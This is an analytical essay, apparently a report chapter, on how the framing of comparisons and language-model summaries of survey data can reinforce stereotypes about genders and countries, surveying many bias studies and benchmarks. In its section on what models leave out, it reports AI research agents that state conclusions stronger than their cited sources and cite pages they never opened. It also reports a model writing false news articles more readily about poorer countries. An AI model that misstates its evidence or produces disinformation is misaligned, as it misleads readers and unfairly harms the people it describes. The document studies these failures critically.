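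Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, gave 512 American adults a short summary of real research that had found no gender difference in maths scores. Groups of 128 each read a different wording of the summary, and another 128 people read nothing. Everyone then had to choose which gender is naturally better at maths, or which has to work harder at it. The table counts an answer as favouring boys if the participant said boys had more natural ability or needed less effort.

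| Wording of the finding | Share favouring boys |
|---|---|
| No summary | 67% |
| "Girls do as well as boys at math" | 71% |
| "Boys do as well as girls at math" | 32% |
| "Girls and boys do equally well at math" | 52% |
| "Boys and girls do equally well at math" | 53% |

Every summary described girls and boys as equal, but one wording left the stereotype unchanged and another reversed it. A repeat of the experiment tested verbal ability, where the stereotype favours girls. Without a summary, 80% of participants favoured girls. The share was 86% when the summary used girls as the standard of comparison and 62% when it used boys.

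In a third experiment, 384 people rated single sentences for bias on a scale from −100 (definitely not biased) to 100 (definitely biased). Sentences like "girls do just as well as boys" averaged −44, so readers thought the slanted wording was fair. Sentences that named both genders together scored even lower, at −71, which suggests readers had some sense of the difference. Asking people whether a generated report looks neutral may therefore miss this kind of slant.

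The size of these effects probably doesn't predict their size in ordinary reading. Participants had to pick a gender and couldn't answer "neither", and many weren't confident in their choice. They may also have reported what they thought the writer believed. But the direction of the effects is clear, and the sentence "child survival in X is now as good as in Portugal" has the same structure as the sentence about girls.

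The wording of a comparison also affects how readers explain it. In *One Group's Advantage or Another Group's Disadvantage*, Bruckmüller and Braun (2020) had mostly British participants read texts that described either women as underrepresented in leadership jobs or men as overrepresented. Some texts also used a metaphor such as the "glass ceiling". Participants then explained the gap in their own words, and the researchers subtracted the share of explanations about men from the share about women.

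In a first study of 228 people, those who read texts about women looked for the cause mainly in women (a score of 0.34), while those who read texts about men looked for it about equally in both sexes (−0.01). The standardised difference, d, was 0.46, a moderate effect. In a preregistered repeat with 495 people, the scores were 0.23 and 0.09, and d was only 0.18. The first study's effect may have been larger because it also used slanted headlines. After reading texts about women, participants suggested relatively more proposals to train or help women, as opposed to changing organisations. But the wording made no reliable difference to how participants rated ready-made proposals. The wording seems to influence which proposals people think of more than which ones they will agree to.

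An earlier experiment by Bruckmüller, Peter Hegarty and Andrea Abele, published in 2012, found this effect with one topic but not another. Among 103 participants, making men the standard in a text about leadership led readers to see the status gap between men and women as larger and more legitimate. A similar text about leisure preferences had no such effect on 113 others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Language That Reinforces Inequality* reports the researchers' advice to use "more than" rather than "less than" where possible, because readers tend to take it more positively.

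Countries differ in wealth and power, so they are more like the leadership case. If the effect carries over, reports that always treat the poor country as the one that needs explaining will lead readers to look for causes inside it. However, Bruckmüller and Braun don't recommend always reversing the comparison. Describing a privileged group's advantage can annoy its members, and in other research people found economic inequality less legitimate when the text focused on the poorer group. A writer who stopped focusing on countries with high child mortality would also neglect the reason the figures are collected.

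### What models leave out when they condense

Everything so far applies to human writers too. Language models raise a further concern, because there is good evidence that many of them slant text in a consistent direction when they condense it.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways a summary could broaden a claim: replacing a quantified claim with a generic statement, moving a finding from the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. The first was the most common. The table gives the share of texts with at least one such broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and some of the models.

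| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models more likely to overgeneralize, and Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess why. They also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize full articles, and compared the results with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

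The measure is arguably too strict. It counts any conclusion broader than the original, even a justified one, so a sensible move into the present tense counts against a model. The human summaries were also written by specialists for other specialists, and a press office might have done much worse. But for survey reports these are the changes that matter, because putting an old figure in the present tense removes its date, and dropping the quantity produces a generic claim that readers can hardly refute.

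*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, higher than laypeople or experts did. The study suggests that models may overuse generics because they overrate how credible generics are. It adds that the models' higher ratings may sometimes be right, since a model has had access to more information than a human participant.

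Newer systems still have this problem. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. They use "smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole. For each main conclusion, one automated agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more meant materially misleading.

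On the largest of the four question sets, 27% of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Of Gemini's conclusions, 35% scored 4 or 5. Outright fabrication was rare. Some of the smoothing may come from models not reading their sources, because another OpenAI model, Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The questions called for research reports, so these percentages don't apply directly to country profiles. But a chatbot that writes a country profile from survey data, UN reports and news articles is doing much the same job.

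These studies measure how broad the conclusions are. The best-known evidence on which facts survive is older and comes from *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), by Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield. They borrowed a method from psychology in which one person retells a story, the next person retells that version, and so on. They had an early version of ChatGPT summarise stories and then summarise its own summaries. Across five experiments, it tended to keep content that was negative, threatening, social, biologically counterintuitive or consistent with gender stereotypes, and to lose the alternatives, as people do in such experiments.

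If current models behave similarly with survey tables, a summary of X would tend to mention the violence and omit the fall in child mortality. Nobody appears to have tested this. I would be cautious about assuming the result holds today, because ChatGPT has changed a great deal since early 2023 and the stories dealt with gender stereotypes, not national ones. A simple test would be to give a model a table with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable figures and count how many of each it mentions.

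### Explaining violence by culture

A report can imply a cause without stating one. WHO estimates that about 42% of women in Hungary and 41% in Mali have experienced partner violence in their lifetime. "In Mali, a mainly Muslim country, 41% of women have experienced partner violence" looks like ordinary background, but "In Hungary, a historically Christian country, 42% of women have experienced partner violence" looks like an accusation against Christianity. Neither sentence gives any evidence that the religion and the violence are connected.

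The philosopher Uma Narayan described this double standard in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997). She compared dowry murders in India, in which a husband or his relatives kill a wife over her family's payments, with killings of women by their partners in the United States. She used figures of about 5,000 dowry murders and about 1,400 American killings a year. Since India had three to four times as many people, she concluded that the problems were similar in size. But Americans tended to explain the Indian deaths by Indian culture or Hinduism, and the American ones by the individuals involved. She called the first kind of explanation "death by culture".

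Her numbers compare one type of killing in India with all partner killings in the United States, so they don't show that women faced equal danger in the two countries. The argument about explanation doesn't depend on the danger being equal. If culture can explain violence, it can do so in either country, and a writer who mentions it for only one needs a reason.

Narayan's argument also does not show that culture is irrelevant. In 2015 Lori Heise and Andreas Kotsadam analysed surveys from 44 countries, most of them poor or middle-income. Partner violence was more common where more people thought wife-beating was justified, where norms gave men authority over women, and where laws disadvantaged women in owning property. This is a correlation, but it is based on measured attitudes and laws. In generated reports, "culture" is usually much vaguer, and is often just the name of a country or religion.

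The Nordic countries are a good test of the double standard, because they rank near the top for gender equality and also report high rates of partner violence. In a survey of 42,000 women published in 2014 by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, 32% of women in Denmark, 30% in Finland and 28% in Sweden said they had experienced physical or sexual violence from a partner since the age of 15, compared with an EU average of 22%. Enrique Gracia and Juan Merlo discussed this in 2016 as the "Nordic paradox".

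One objection is that Nordic women are simply more willing to tell an interviewer about violence. WHO accepts that stigma and fear keep many women from reporting it, and that the extent of this varies between countries. Gracia and colleagues examined part of the objection in 2019 by comparing the answers of Swedish and Spanish women. The questions seemed to measure the same thing in both countries, which makes it less likely that the two groups understood them differently. Swedish women still reported more violence, but the comparison can't rule out that Spanish women were more reluctant to answer yes across all the questions.

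The period matters as well. In WHO's estimates, lifetime partner violence is 25.2% in Northern Europe and 15.5% in Southern Europe, a wide gap. For the past 12 months the figures are 3.9% and 3.0%, and their uncertainty intervals overlap. Women who have had more partners have had more chances to meet a violent one, which could raise the lifetime figure without making any given relationship more dangerous. (WHO's Northern Europe also includes Britain, which has more people than all the Nordic countries together, so this is only a rough check.)

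Narayan's argument partly fits the debate. The word "paradox" shows that people expected a low figure, and doubts about measurement arose quickly. A high figure for Papua New Guinea surprises fewer readers and invites fewer such doubts. But researchers have offered social explanations for the Nordic figures too, including heavy drinking and a backlash by men against women's independence. The argument about disclosure also doesn't help poorer countries' reputations, because if women keep quiet most where stigma is strongest, correcting for under-reporting could raise the figures of some poor countries more than Sweden's. A fair report would mention under-reporting in both cases, whichever country that favours.

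### One table, four accurate reports

The following rows are from WHO's estimates for 2023 and cover women aged 15 to 49. Figures are percentages, with uncertainty intervals in brackets. The two columns on partner violence include only women who have ever had a husband or partner.

| Region | Partner violence, past 12 months | Partner violence, lifetime | Sexual violence by someone else, since age 15 |
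|---|---|---|---|
| World | 13.7 (11.8 to 16.6) | 25.8 (23.7 to 28.8) | 8.4 (6.6 to 11.6) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 19.0 (17.2 to 21.1) | 31.9 (29.7 to 34.5) | 7.2 (6.0 to 8.9) |
| Northern America | 7.6 (2.3 to 23.4) | 29.2 (21.3 to 36.4) | 12.4 (5.4 to 22.7) |
| Northern Europe | 3.9 (2.7 to 5.6) | 25.2 (21.4 to 29.2) | 15.7 (12.8 to 18.9) |

Nobody has tried the four versions below on readers, so the inferences are predictions, based partly on the wording experiments.

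A report might say, *"Women with a current or former partner are two and a half times as likely to have experienced partner violence in the past year in sub-Saharan Africa as in Northern America."* The ratio is correct, since the estimates are 19.0% and 7.6%. But using Northern America as the standard makes sub-Saharan Africa the case to be explained, and many readers will look for the explanation in African men. The sentence also omits the interval around the Northern American estimate, which reaches 23.4%, higher than the estimate for sub-Saharan Africa.

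*About three in ten women who have ever had a partner have experienced violence from one, both in Northern America and in sub-Saharan Africa.* This sentence is equally calm and accurate, and it suggests that the problem is much the same everywhere. It would reassure a reader worried about stereotypes, but it would not help someone deciding where to fund shelters, who needs to know about recent violence.

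*Women in Northern Europe are more than twice as likely as women in sub-Saharan Africa to have experienced sexual violence from someone other than a partner.* This sentence makes Europeans look dangerous, but WHO warns that part of such differences comes from the surveys. Many surveys in richer countries ask about a wider range of acts. Until recently, the DHS recorded sexual violence by a non-partner only if it was the woman's first experience of forced sex or unwanted sexual acts. It therefore missed women abused by a non-partner after a husband had abused them, which accounts for some of the apparent safety of African women in these figures.

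*WHO estimates that in 2023, 19.0% of women aged 15–49 in sub-Saharan Africa who had ever had a partner had experienced physical or sexual violence from one in the past 12 months. National estimates varied widely, from 41.0% in Sierra Leone to 19.6% in Nigeria and lower elsewhere. The estimate for Northern America was 7.6%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 23.4%. Lifetime rates in the two regions were similar, at 31.9% and 29.2%. Under-reporting affects all these figures, and they do not show what caused the violence.*

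Readers of this version can still conclude that recent partner violence is probably more common in sub-Saharan Africa, as the data suggest, but the wording encourages them less to see it as a trait of Africans. The version is still selective, since it leaves out Northern Europe and sexual violence by non-partners. It is also several times as long as the others, and if someone asks a chatbot to shorten it, the interval and the national differences are likely to be among the first details cut.

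## What amplification means, and what models have been measured to write about countries

A chatbot that cuts a careful report down to two sentences may make a country look worse, but whether it has amplified a stereotype depends on what its summary is compared with. The warning in TaTA doesn't specify a comparison. The obvious candidates are the table the model received, the text it was trained on, and actual conditions in the country.

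### Three baselines

To amplify a stereotype is to strengthen the link between a group and a trait beyond a stated baseline. The simplest measure divides one share by another:

A = (share of outputs about the group that contain the trait) / (baseline share)

If A is above 1, the model has amplified the link. If A is below 1, the model has weakened it.

Suppose a ministry in the invented country X has a survey table in which 30% of married women report violence from their husbands, but 40% have experienced it, since some didn't tell the interviewer. The ministry asks a model for 1,000 short portraits of married women to go with the table, and the husband is violent in 360 of them. Suppose also that 60% of the passages about marriages in X in the model's training text mention violence, because newspapers rarely cover peaceful marriages.

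| Baseline | Baseline share | A |
|---|---|---|
| The table | 30% | 1.2 |
| The training text | 60% | 0.6 |
| The world | 40% | 0.9 |

The same portraits amplify the link relative to the table and weaken it relative to the training text and the world. A developer who said the model had toned down what it learned and a critic who said it had exaggerated the survey would both be right. If the survey is old and the true share is now only 24%, the last value rises to 1.5.

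For a report based on a table, the table is the natural baseline, because the model's task was to report it and any user can check the result. The training text matters more to developers, who want to know whether a fault comes from the data or from how the model used it. Outsiders can seldom use this baseline, since companies don't usually publish their main models' training data. It is also a weak standard. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that removing amplification in this sense only brings a bias back to its level in the training data. By that standard, the model in the example could have put violent husbands in 600 portraits without amplifying anything it had learned.

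To judge whether readers get a false picture, researchers should compare generated reports with actual conditions in a country. But in many poorer countries the survey is the best evidence of those conditions, so in practice they would have to use the same number for both the survey and actual conditions.

Some researchers instead measure distance from an ideal. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts less schooling for people from developing countries. If the statistics agree, the model is unbiased relative to the real world but biased relative to an ideal world in which schooling doesn't depend on where a person is born. They argue that most work on bias against people uses the ideal, and that many tests of bias about countries have no clear baseline. The ideal would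 suit survey reports poorly, because a model could meet it by giving every country the same child mortality rate.

Like the measure of representativeness, A can be large for a rare trait even when the difference in shares is small, while a trait that half the population shares can never score higher than 2. Also, a high value for one country doesn't show a stereotype about that country. A model that tends to write dramatic stories might put violent husbands in 36% of its portraits of women from any country. To find out, a tester would need to compare the result with that for a second country with a similar true rate.

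### The direction of the link

The ratio above is based on the share of women from X who have violent husbands. A model writing about a violent husband could also say that he comes from X. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that an earlier measure mixed up these two directions, and proposed one that separates them.

The examples come from models that label photographs. In one collection, 70% of the people pictured with keyboards were men, but when a model labelled the photographs, men made up 83% of the people it put with keyboards. The fault lay in how the model predicted gender. In pictures that contained a keyboard, it labelled the person a man 78% of the time instead of 70%. It found keyboards less often than it should have in pictures of men, in 0.20% of them rather than 0.32%. A developer who concluded from the 83% that the model had learned that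 men use computers, and tried to fix its recognition of keyboards, would have worked on the wrong part.

The new measure gives a separate score for each direction. It identifies groups and labels that occur together more often than chance would predict, then measures whether the model's mistakes strengthen or weaken those patterns. It also adjusts for group size. The collection had about two and a half times as many men as women, so men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, even though ovens were associated with women once group size is taken into account. Similarly, a large country can supply most of the stories about violence in a collection because it supplies most of the stories overall.

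A model that makes no mistakes scores zero on this measure, however unequal its data are, because the measure treats the patterns in the data as correct. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge this limitation.

In survey reports, the group-to-trait direction matters when a user asks about marriage in a country and the model brings up violence unprompted. The trait-to-group direction matters when a user asks for an example of a woman living with HIV and the model gives her a Kenyan name. Testers who look only at country profiles will miss the second case. Prose is also harder to score than labels because someone must first decide which sentences express the trait. Researchers have begun to adapt directional measures to image captions, which are also written in sentences, and *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman* (2025) compares several of these attempts.

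### Early tests on GPT-2 and on ratings of places

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continued whatever text a user gave it. In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (2023), Venkit, Gautam and colleagues gave it openings such as "The French people are" for 193 nationalities and generated 100 stories for each. The program VADER scored the stories from −1 to +1 based on their positive and negative words. For comparison, the researchers also scored 50 English-language news articles from or about each country.

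| Nationality | GPT-2's stories | News articles | News minus GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.375 | 0.501 | 0.126 |
| United Kingdom | 0.287 | 0.102 | −0.185 |
| Sierra Leone | −0.702 | 0.232 | 0.934 |
| South Sudan | −0.728 | 0.169 | 0.897 |

GPT-2's text about South Sudan and Sierra Leone was far more negative than press coverage, and its text about Britain was more positive. The average gap between GPT-2 and the press was 0.83 for the five nationalities with GPT-2's lowest scores and 0.11 for the five with its highest.

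This is one of the few attempts to compare what a model writes about countries with what people write, but it uses news articles as a stand-in for GPT-2's training text, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. An opening like "The French people are" also invites generalisations, unlike an ordinary news article about a French football club. The gaps in the table are probably too large, because the researchers picked the countries with the most extreme GPT-2 scores, and extreme scores are partly due to chance. Across all countries the differences were smaller. The average was 0.25 for high-income countries and 0.09 for low-income ones.

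A story can also use negative words without stereotyping. The most frequent adjectives in the South Sudanese stories included "dead", "desperate" and "poor", which could appear in a sympathetic account of a war. They also included "illegal", which is harder to justify.

ChatGPT's texts were much politer. *Quite Good, but Not Enough* (2024) reports that ChatGPT rated its own texts about countries as basically neutral. But when human annotators compared the texts in pairs, their preferences followed national income, happiness and human development, and the texts that seemed most likely to offend were mainly about African countries such as Chad and Mauritania. Pairwise comparisons rank texts even if all of them are acceptable, so they show that the old pattern persisted but not how strong it was.

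In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of about 2,000 places. They asked the models to rate each place on a range of topics from 0.0 to 9.9, replying with only the number. Some topics had a true answer, such as infant mortality. Others were judgements that nobody should make about a place, such as the average morality, intelligence or attractiveness of its residents.

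The researchers compared the ratings with real data using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put places in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of infant mortality had a correlation of 0.81 with the true rates. Its ratings of intelligence had a correlation of 0.70 with infant survival, the highest for any of the sensitive topics, so it tended to rate people as less intelligent in places where more infants die. The test doesn't show that the model inferred one from the other, since both could follow from a general association with poverty. Still, the result is close to what TaTA's makers feared, which was that a health statistic would line up with a judgment of the people it describes.

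A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. GPT-4 Turbo gave many places identical or nearly identical ratings on sensitive topics, and some of its preferences showed up only in the probabilities behind its answers, in differences as small as the fourth decimal place. Manvi and colleagues therefore built a second score:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions that the model answered. A model can get a low score by giving every place the same rating, rating at random or refusing to answer. For morality, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.01 and Gemini Pro scored 0.77. A user could have noticed Gemini Pro's preferences but not GPT-4 Turbo's.

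### Foreign characters in generated stories

*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examined 500,000 short stories set in the United States for characters with another nationality. Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed, rather than by what its members are given or denied. Among stories about two people of unequal standing, such as a doctor and a patient, the study found 8,919 foreign characters in the subordinate role and 145 in the dominant one. That ratio, 61.5 to 1, is the largest in this literature.

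Most of that ratio probably comes from the prompts. A typical one asked for a story about "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need". Because the doctor is American, any Guatemalan in the story is almost certainly the patient. The models are also old. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2 all date from 2023 or earlier.

A comparison among the foreign characters is more informative, because the prompts labelled the leading character American whatever country the other one came from. Nguyen and colleagues grouped countries by the roles their people played:

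| Countries | Most common role | Share of portrayals |
|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee, mentored by a software developer | 59% |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient, treated by a doctor | 58% |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient, treated by a nurse | 51% |
| Fourteen countries including France, Japan, Brazil and Cuba | Friend who learns a new skill | 20% |

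The researchers also measured the variety of portrayals using entropy, which is higher when a group's characters are spread more evenly over the 150 possible roles. The group that includes Kenya and Haiti scored 2.90, and the group that includes France and Japan scored 4.27. Each extra point doubles the equivalent number of evenly filled roles, so these scores correspond to about 7 roles and about 19. Small samples lower measured entropy, and some of the poorer countries appeared only a few dozen times or fewer, so the true contrast may be smaller.

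The important finding for health reports is that when these models put a Kenyan or a Haitian in an American story, they usually portrayed that person as a patient. American doctors do work in clinics in Guatemala and Haiti, but nobody knows what share of real encounters between Americans and Haitians are between doctor and patient, so there is no real-world baseline for comparison.

In a second study, the researchers used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to generate 292,500 stories, 1,500 with a person from each of 195 countries in the leading role. Only 172 stories contained a character from another country, always in the subordinate role. Twenty-one of those had a lead from the United States, more than for any other country. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that American settings make the bias worse. The figures fit that conclusion, but 172 stories are weak evidence for a claim about 195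 countries.

The settings still differed. Phrases such as "bustling market" and "mango tree" distinguished stories about people from Africa, Asia and Latin America, while "semester end" and "final exam" distinguished stories about richer countries. In one story, an insurance salesman in Kabul finds that insurance is a foreign concept there. Mentioning mango trees is not insulting, and mangoes do grow in many of these countries, but the lack of exams is more worrying because students in cities such as Nairobi take them too.

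### StereoTales and the newer models

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models wrote over 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income or an origin in sub-Saharan Africa, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The model made up everything else, and three other models then extracted details such as the character's age, religion and schooling from the story.

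The researchers measured each association by its lift:

Lift = P(b | a) / P(b)

The lift of an association between traits a and b is the share of characters with trait b among those whose prompt fixed trait a, divided by the share with trait b among all the model's characters. The researchers kept associations with a lift of at least 2 that were unlikely to be due to chance. A group of 247 people living in Britain rated how harmful the remaining 784 associations were, and judged 118 of them to reinforce a harmful stereotype. Every model produced some of these, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and more capable models did no better.

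Most of the harmful associations concern class, work, age or sexuality. The published tables include a smaller number about regions of origin:

| The prompt fixed | Models tended to add | Models affected | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American origin | Basic education | 14 of 23 | 2.4 |
| Oceanian origin | Basic education | 4 of 23 | 2.4 |
| Sub-Saharan African origin | A job in agriculture | 2 of 23 | 3.4 |
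| Sub-Saharan African origin | Widowhood | 1 of 23 | 2.2 |
| Christian religion | Sub-Saharan African origin | 18 of 23 | 3.4 |
| Low income | Sub-Saharan African origin | 3 of 23 | 2.3 |

The last two rows show which group models chose when given a trait. When prompts described a character only as poor, three models made the character African more than twice as often as they did in general.

Lift uses the model's other stories as its baseline, so it doesn't show whether a model exaggerates patterns in the world or in its training text. In StereoTales, basic education means high school or less. If a model gave 10% of all its characters a basic education, a lift of 2.4 would mean that 24% of its Latin American characters had one. Most adults in Latin America have no higher education, so the stories would make Latin Americans look less educated than other characters but more educated than they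 are in reality.

When Le Jeune and colleagues analysed each language separately, they found a link between North American origin and basic education in nine of the ten languages, so the pattern isn't simply a split between rich and poor regions either.

StereoTales is mildly reassuring on the subjects the DHS covers, since none of the 118 harmful associations links a region of origin to poor health or to having children. But the test could easily have missed a link with having children, because a trait shared by more than half of all characters can't reach a lift of 2, and a great many adults in stories have children. The researchers recorded only whether characters had children, not how many, and had no category for HIV or domestic violence.

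A model's harmful associations vary widely by language. About half appeared in at most two of the ten languages, and a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages of developing countries. StereoTales covers none of TaTA's four sub-Saharan African languages. The raters could also have missed stereotypes that matter outside Britain, so the researchers treat their counts as minimums.

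### What forced choices can show

Many tests do not allow the model a neutral answer. In DebateBias-8K, the benchmark from *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025), every reply must start by naming a "MODERN GROUP" and a "STEREOTYPED GROUP" from five options (Western, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans). The paper describes the benchmark as open-ended because the models write debates between two experts. Four models produced 100,800 debates in seven languages.

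In English debates about women's rights, the models cast Arabs as the stereotyped group between 86% and nearly 100% of the time. In debates about economic backwardness, GPT-4o chose Africans 58% of the time and Llama 3 chose them 30% of the time. Random choice would select each group 20% of the time, so GPT-4o's A for Africans against that baseline is 2.9.

Random choice is the wrong baseline for this question. If someone asks which group people stereotype as backward, the correct answer is a group that people do stereotype that way, and a sociologist who deplored the stereotype would give the same answer. The prompt even gives the model the role of a "sociocultural bias analyst". The results show that the models can identify common stereotypes and will write speeches around them on request, but not that they would include them in a report on Nigeria.

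The comparison between languages is more useful because the instructions stayed the same. GPT-4o chose Africans as the backward group 58% of the time in English and 77% in Nigerian Pidgin. In debates about terrorism, it made Africans the modern side 3% of the time in English and 65% in Swahili. Saeed and colleagues stress that bias grows in languages with less training text, but in these debates GPT-4o portrayed Africans more favourably in Swahili than in English.

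*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions that required a choice, usually in a single word. In one, candidates from India and the UK are competing for the only interview slot. The score is the share of questions on which the model picked a side, multiplied by ten, and a higher score is meant to show more bias. In tests from the summer of 2024, GPT-3.5 scored 9.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.5. However, the score measures willingness to choose. A model that chose at random every time would score the maximum of 10 without favouring any country, and a model that sensibly picks Spain over India to win a football final is marked as more biased. Models score better by avoiding questions about origin, whether or not the question has a good answer.

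*The Silicon Gaze* (2026), by Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham, worked on a far larger scale, with about 20 million queries asking ChatGPT to compare places. A sample of that size measures the model's preferences very precisely when it is pressed to compare, but it doesn't show how often those preferences affect an answer when nobody asks for a comparison.

A forced choice is more informative when it can be checked against a record. Choi and colleagues had four models vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, and compared the votes with the real ones. If Britain had voted against a resolution and the model voted in favour on its behalf, Britain's score went up by one. The votes the models cast for Western members were more supportive than the real ones.

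In another test, Choi and colleagues told the models that a resolution had been vetoed, when it had actually passed, and asked who had cast the veto. The models named Russia disproportionately. The researchers count this as bias because no member had voted against the resolution. But Russia, counting the Soviet Union's votes, has used its veto more than any other member, so it is the best guess if a veto did occur.

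A model's results in one test format don't reliably predict its results in another. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 99.7% of the questions correctly in BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of social bias, yet it produced harmful associations in StereoTales, like every other model. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests on ten leading models and found that the tests ranked the models differently for bias. Most of the scores concern gender, but there is no obvious reason to expect more consistent rankings for bias about countries.

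Forced choices resemble some ordinary use, since people ask chatbots which country is most dangerous or where men treat women worst, and some insist on a one-word answer. But forced choices are weak evidence of how a model would summarize a table, because the model is given the numbers and can describe them without choosing between peoples.

### The same chart under sixty names

In *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) ran the test that comes closest to generating a country report. They removed the country names from 100 charts of national statistics, then asked six models to summarise each chart as if it described each of 60 countries in turn, 20 each from the high-, middle- and low-income groups. That produced 36,000 responses. Two other models rated how positive each response was, from 1 to 10, and their ratings agreed closely with those of human raters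 on a sample of 150.

This design uses the source as the baseline. The chart is identical every time, so if a model's tone changes systematically with the country, the change comes from the name. Sixty countries make 1,770 pairs, and the researchers counted the pairs whose ratings differed significantly:

| Model | Pairs with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 29% |
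| Phi-3.5 | 28% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 27% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% |
| Qwen2-VL | 15% |

At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce about 5%. Four of the models described high-income countries more favourably than low-income ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2-VL showed no significant difference between income groups. (The statistics for this comparison need checking, because the published table pairs test scores near −27 with p-values such as 0.72, and a score that extreme should come with a p-value of practically zero.)

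When Gemini 1.5 Flash was given a chart in which unemployment fell slightly with some ups and downs, it emphasised the fall and praised the government under Australia's name, but called the fluctuations alarming under South Sudan's. The model could do this without getting any number wrong, because it focused on a different feature of the line each time. GPT-4o-mini treated a falling birth rate as good news for the Netherlands and bad news for Chad. Many demographers would say the opposite, because Chad has one of the highest birth rates in the world and the Netherlands has a low one.

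The test provides only limited evidence about survey reports. Its prompt asked for an opinion about the country as well as a summary, although TaTA's makers told users not to seek such opinions. The ratings measured how positive the text was, and a negative sentence about a health system isn't a stereotype about the people who depend on it. Most of the charts showed economic data. The models were small or cheap ones from around 2024, much less capable than those that now connect to the DHS database.

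Attaching one country's numbers to another's name also creates a problem, because part of the difference in tone could be legitimate context. Information about South Sudan in a model's training data may justify doubting a smooth unemployment series from there, or connecting a fluctuation to the civil war. Context is a less convincing defence for the birth rates.

*To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026) measured how often Llama 3.3 70B would write a false news article on request when only the country and its details changed. The model complied more often for countries with a lower score on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. It may therefore be easier to get the model to invent a health scare about a poor country than about a rich one. The test covers only false articles, whereas TaTA's warning also applies to accurate figures.

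### The missing test

None of these studies measures stereotyping in reports that a model has written from real survey tables. Most use stories, ratings, debates or forced choices. Mahbub and colleagues did use charts, but they scored tone rather than stereotyping. None of the studies varies the country in a report on HIV, fertility or partner violence. Such a test may exist in the medical or demographic literature, but there doesn't seem to be a well-known one in the work on bias in language models. The evidence gives reason to suspect that the name of a poor country changes how some models describe its data, but it isn't enough to estimate how much current models amplify stereotypes when they summarise a DHS table.

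The experiment wouldn't be difficult. A tester could take Hungary and Mali, which have nearly equal rates of partner violence, and give a model each country's row of data three times: under its own name, under the other country's name and under no name. Each time, the tester would ask for a short neutral summary. Human readers who couldn't see the name would then mark every summary that made a generic claim about the country's men, explained the violence by culture or religion, or judged the country's people.

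The row of figures contains none of these things, so the table's baseline is zero and calculating the ratio A would require dividing by zero. The tester would have to compare the rates under the two names instead. The version with exchanged names would show whether the difference follows the name or the figures, and the version without a name would show how the model writes when no country is named. If 10% of the Hungarian summaries and 15% of the Malian ones contained such a claim, it would take about 700 summaries per country to detect the difference reliably. A model could write that many in an afternoon, but people would need longer to mark them.

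## What readers and officials conclude from such reports

If testers found that models describe Mali's figures more harshly than Hungary's, they would still have to find out whether this changes what readers think of Malians. Even an accurate, evenly worded figure can move opinions in either direction. Someone who assumed that most men in a country beat their wives should think better of those men after learning that 30% of women there report violence, but someone who had never thought about the country may well think worse of them.

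In two American experiments published in 2020, the economists Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal gave half of the participants five accurate statistics about immigration, a subject on which people often guess wrong. Those participants became more favourable towards legal immigrants, and the change was still there a month later. Most of the change came from Republicans and others who had started with more negative views.

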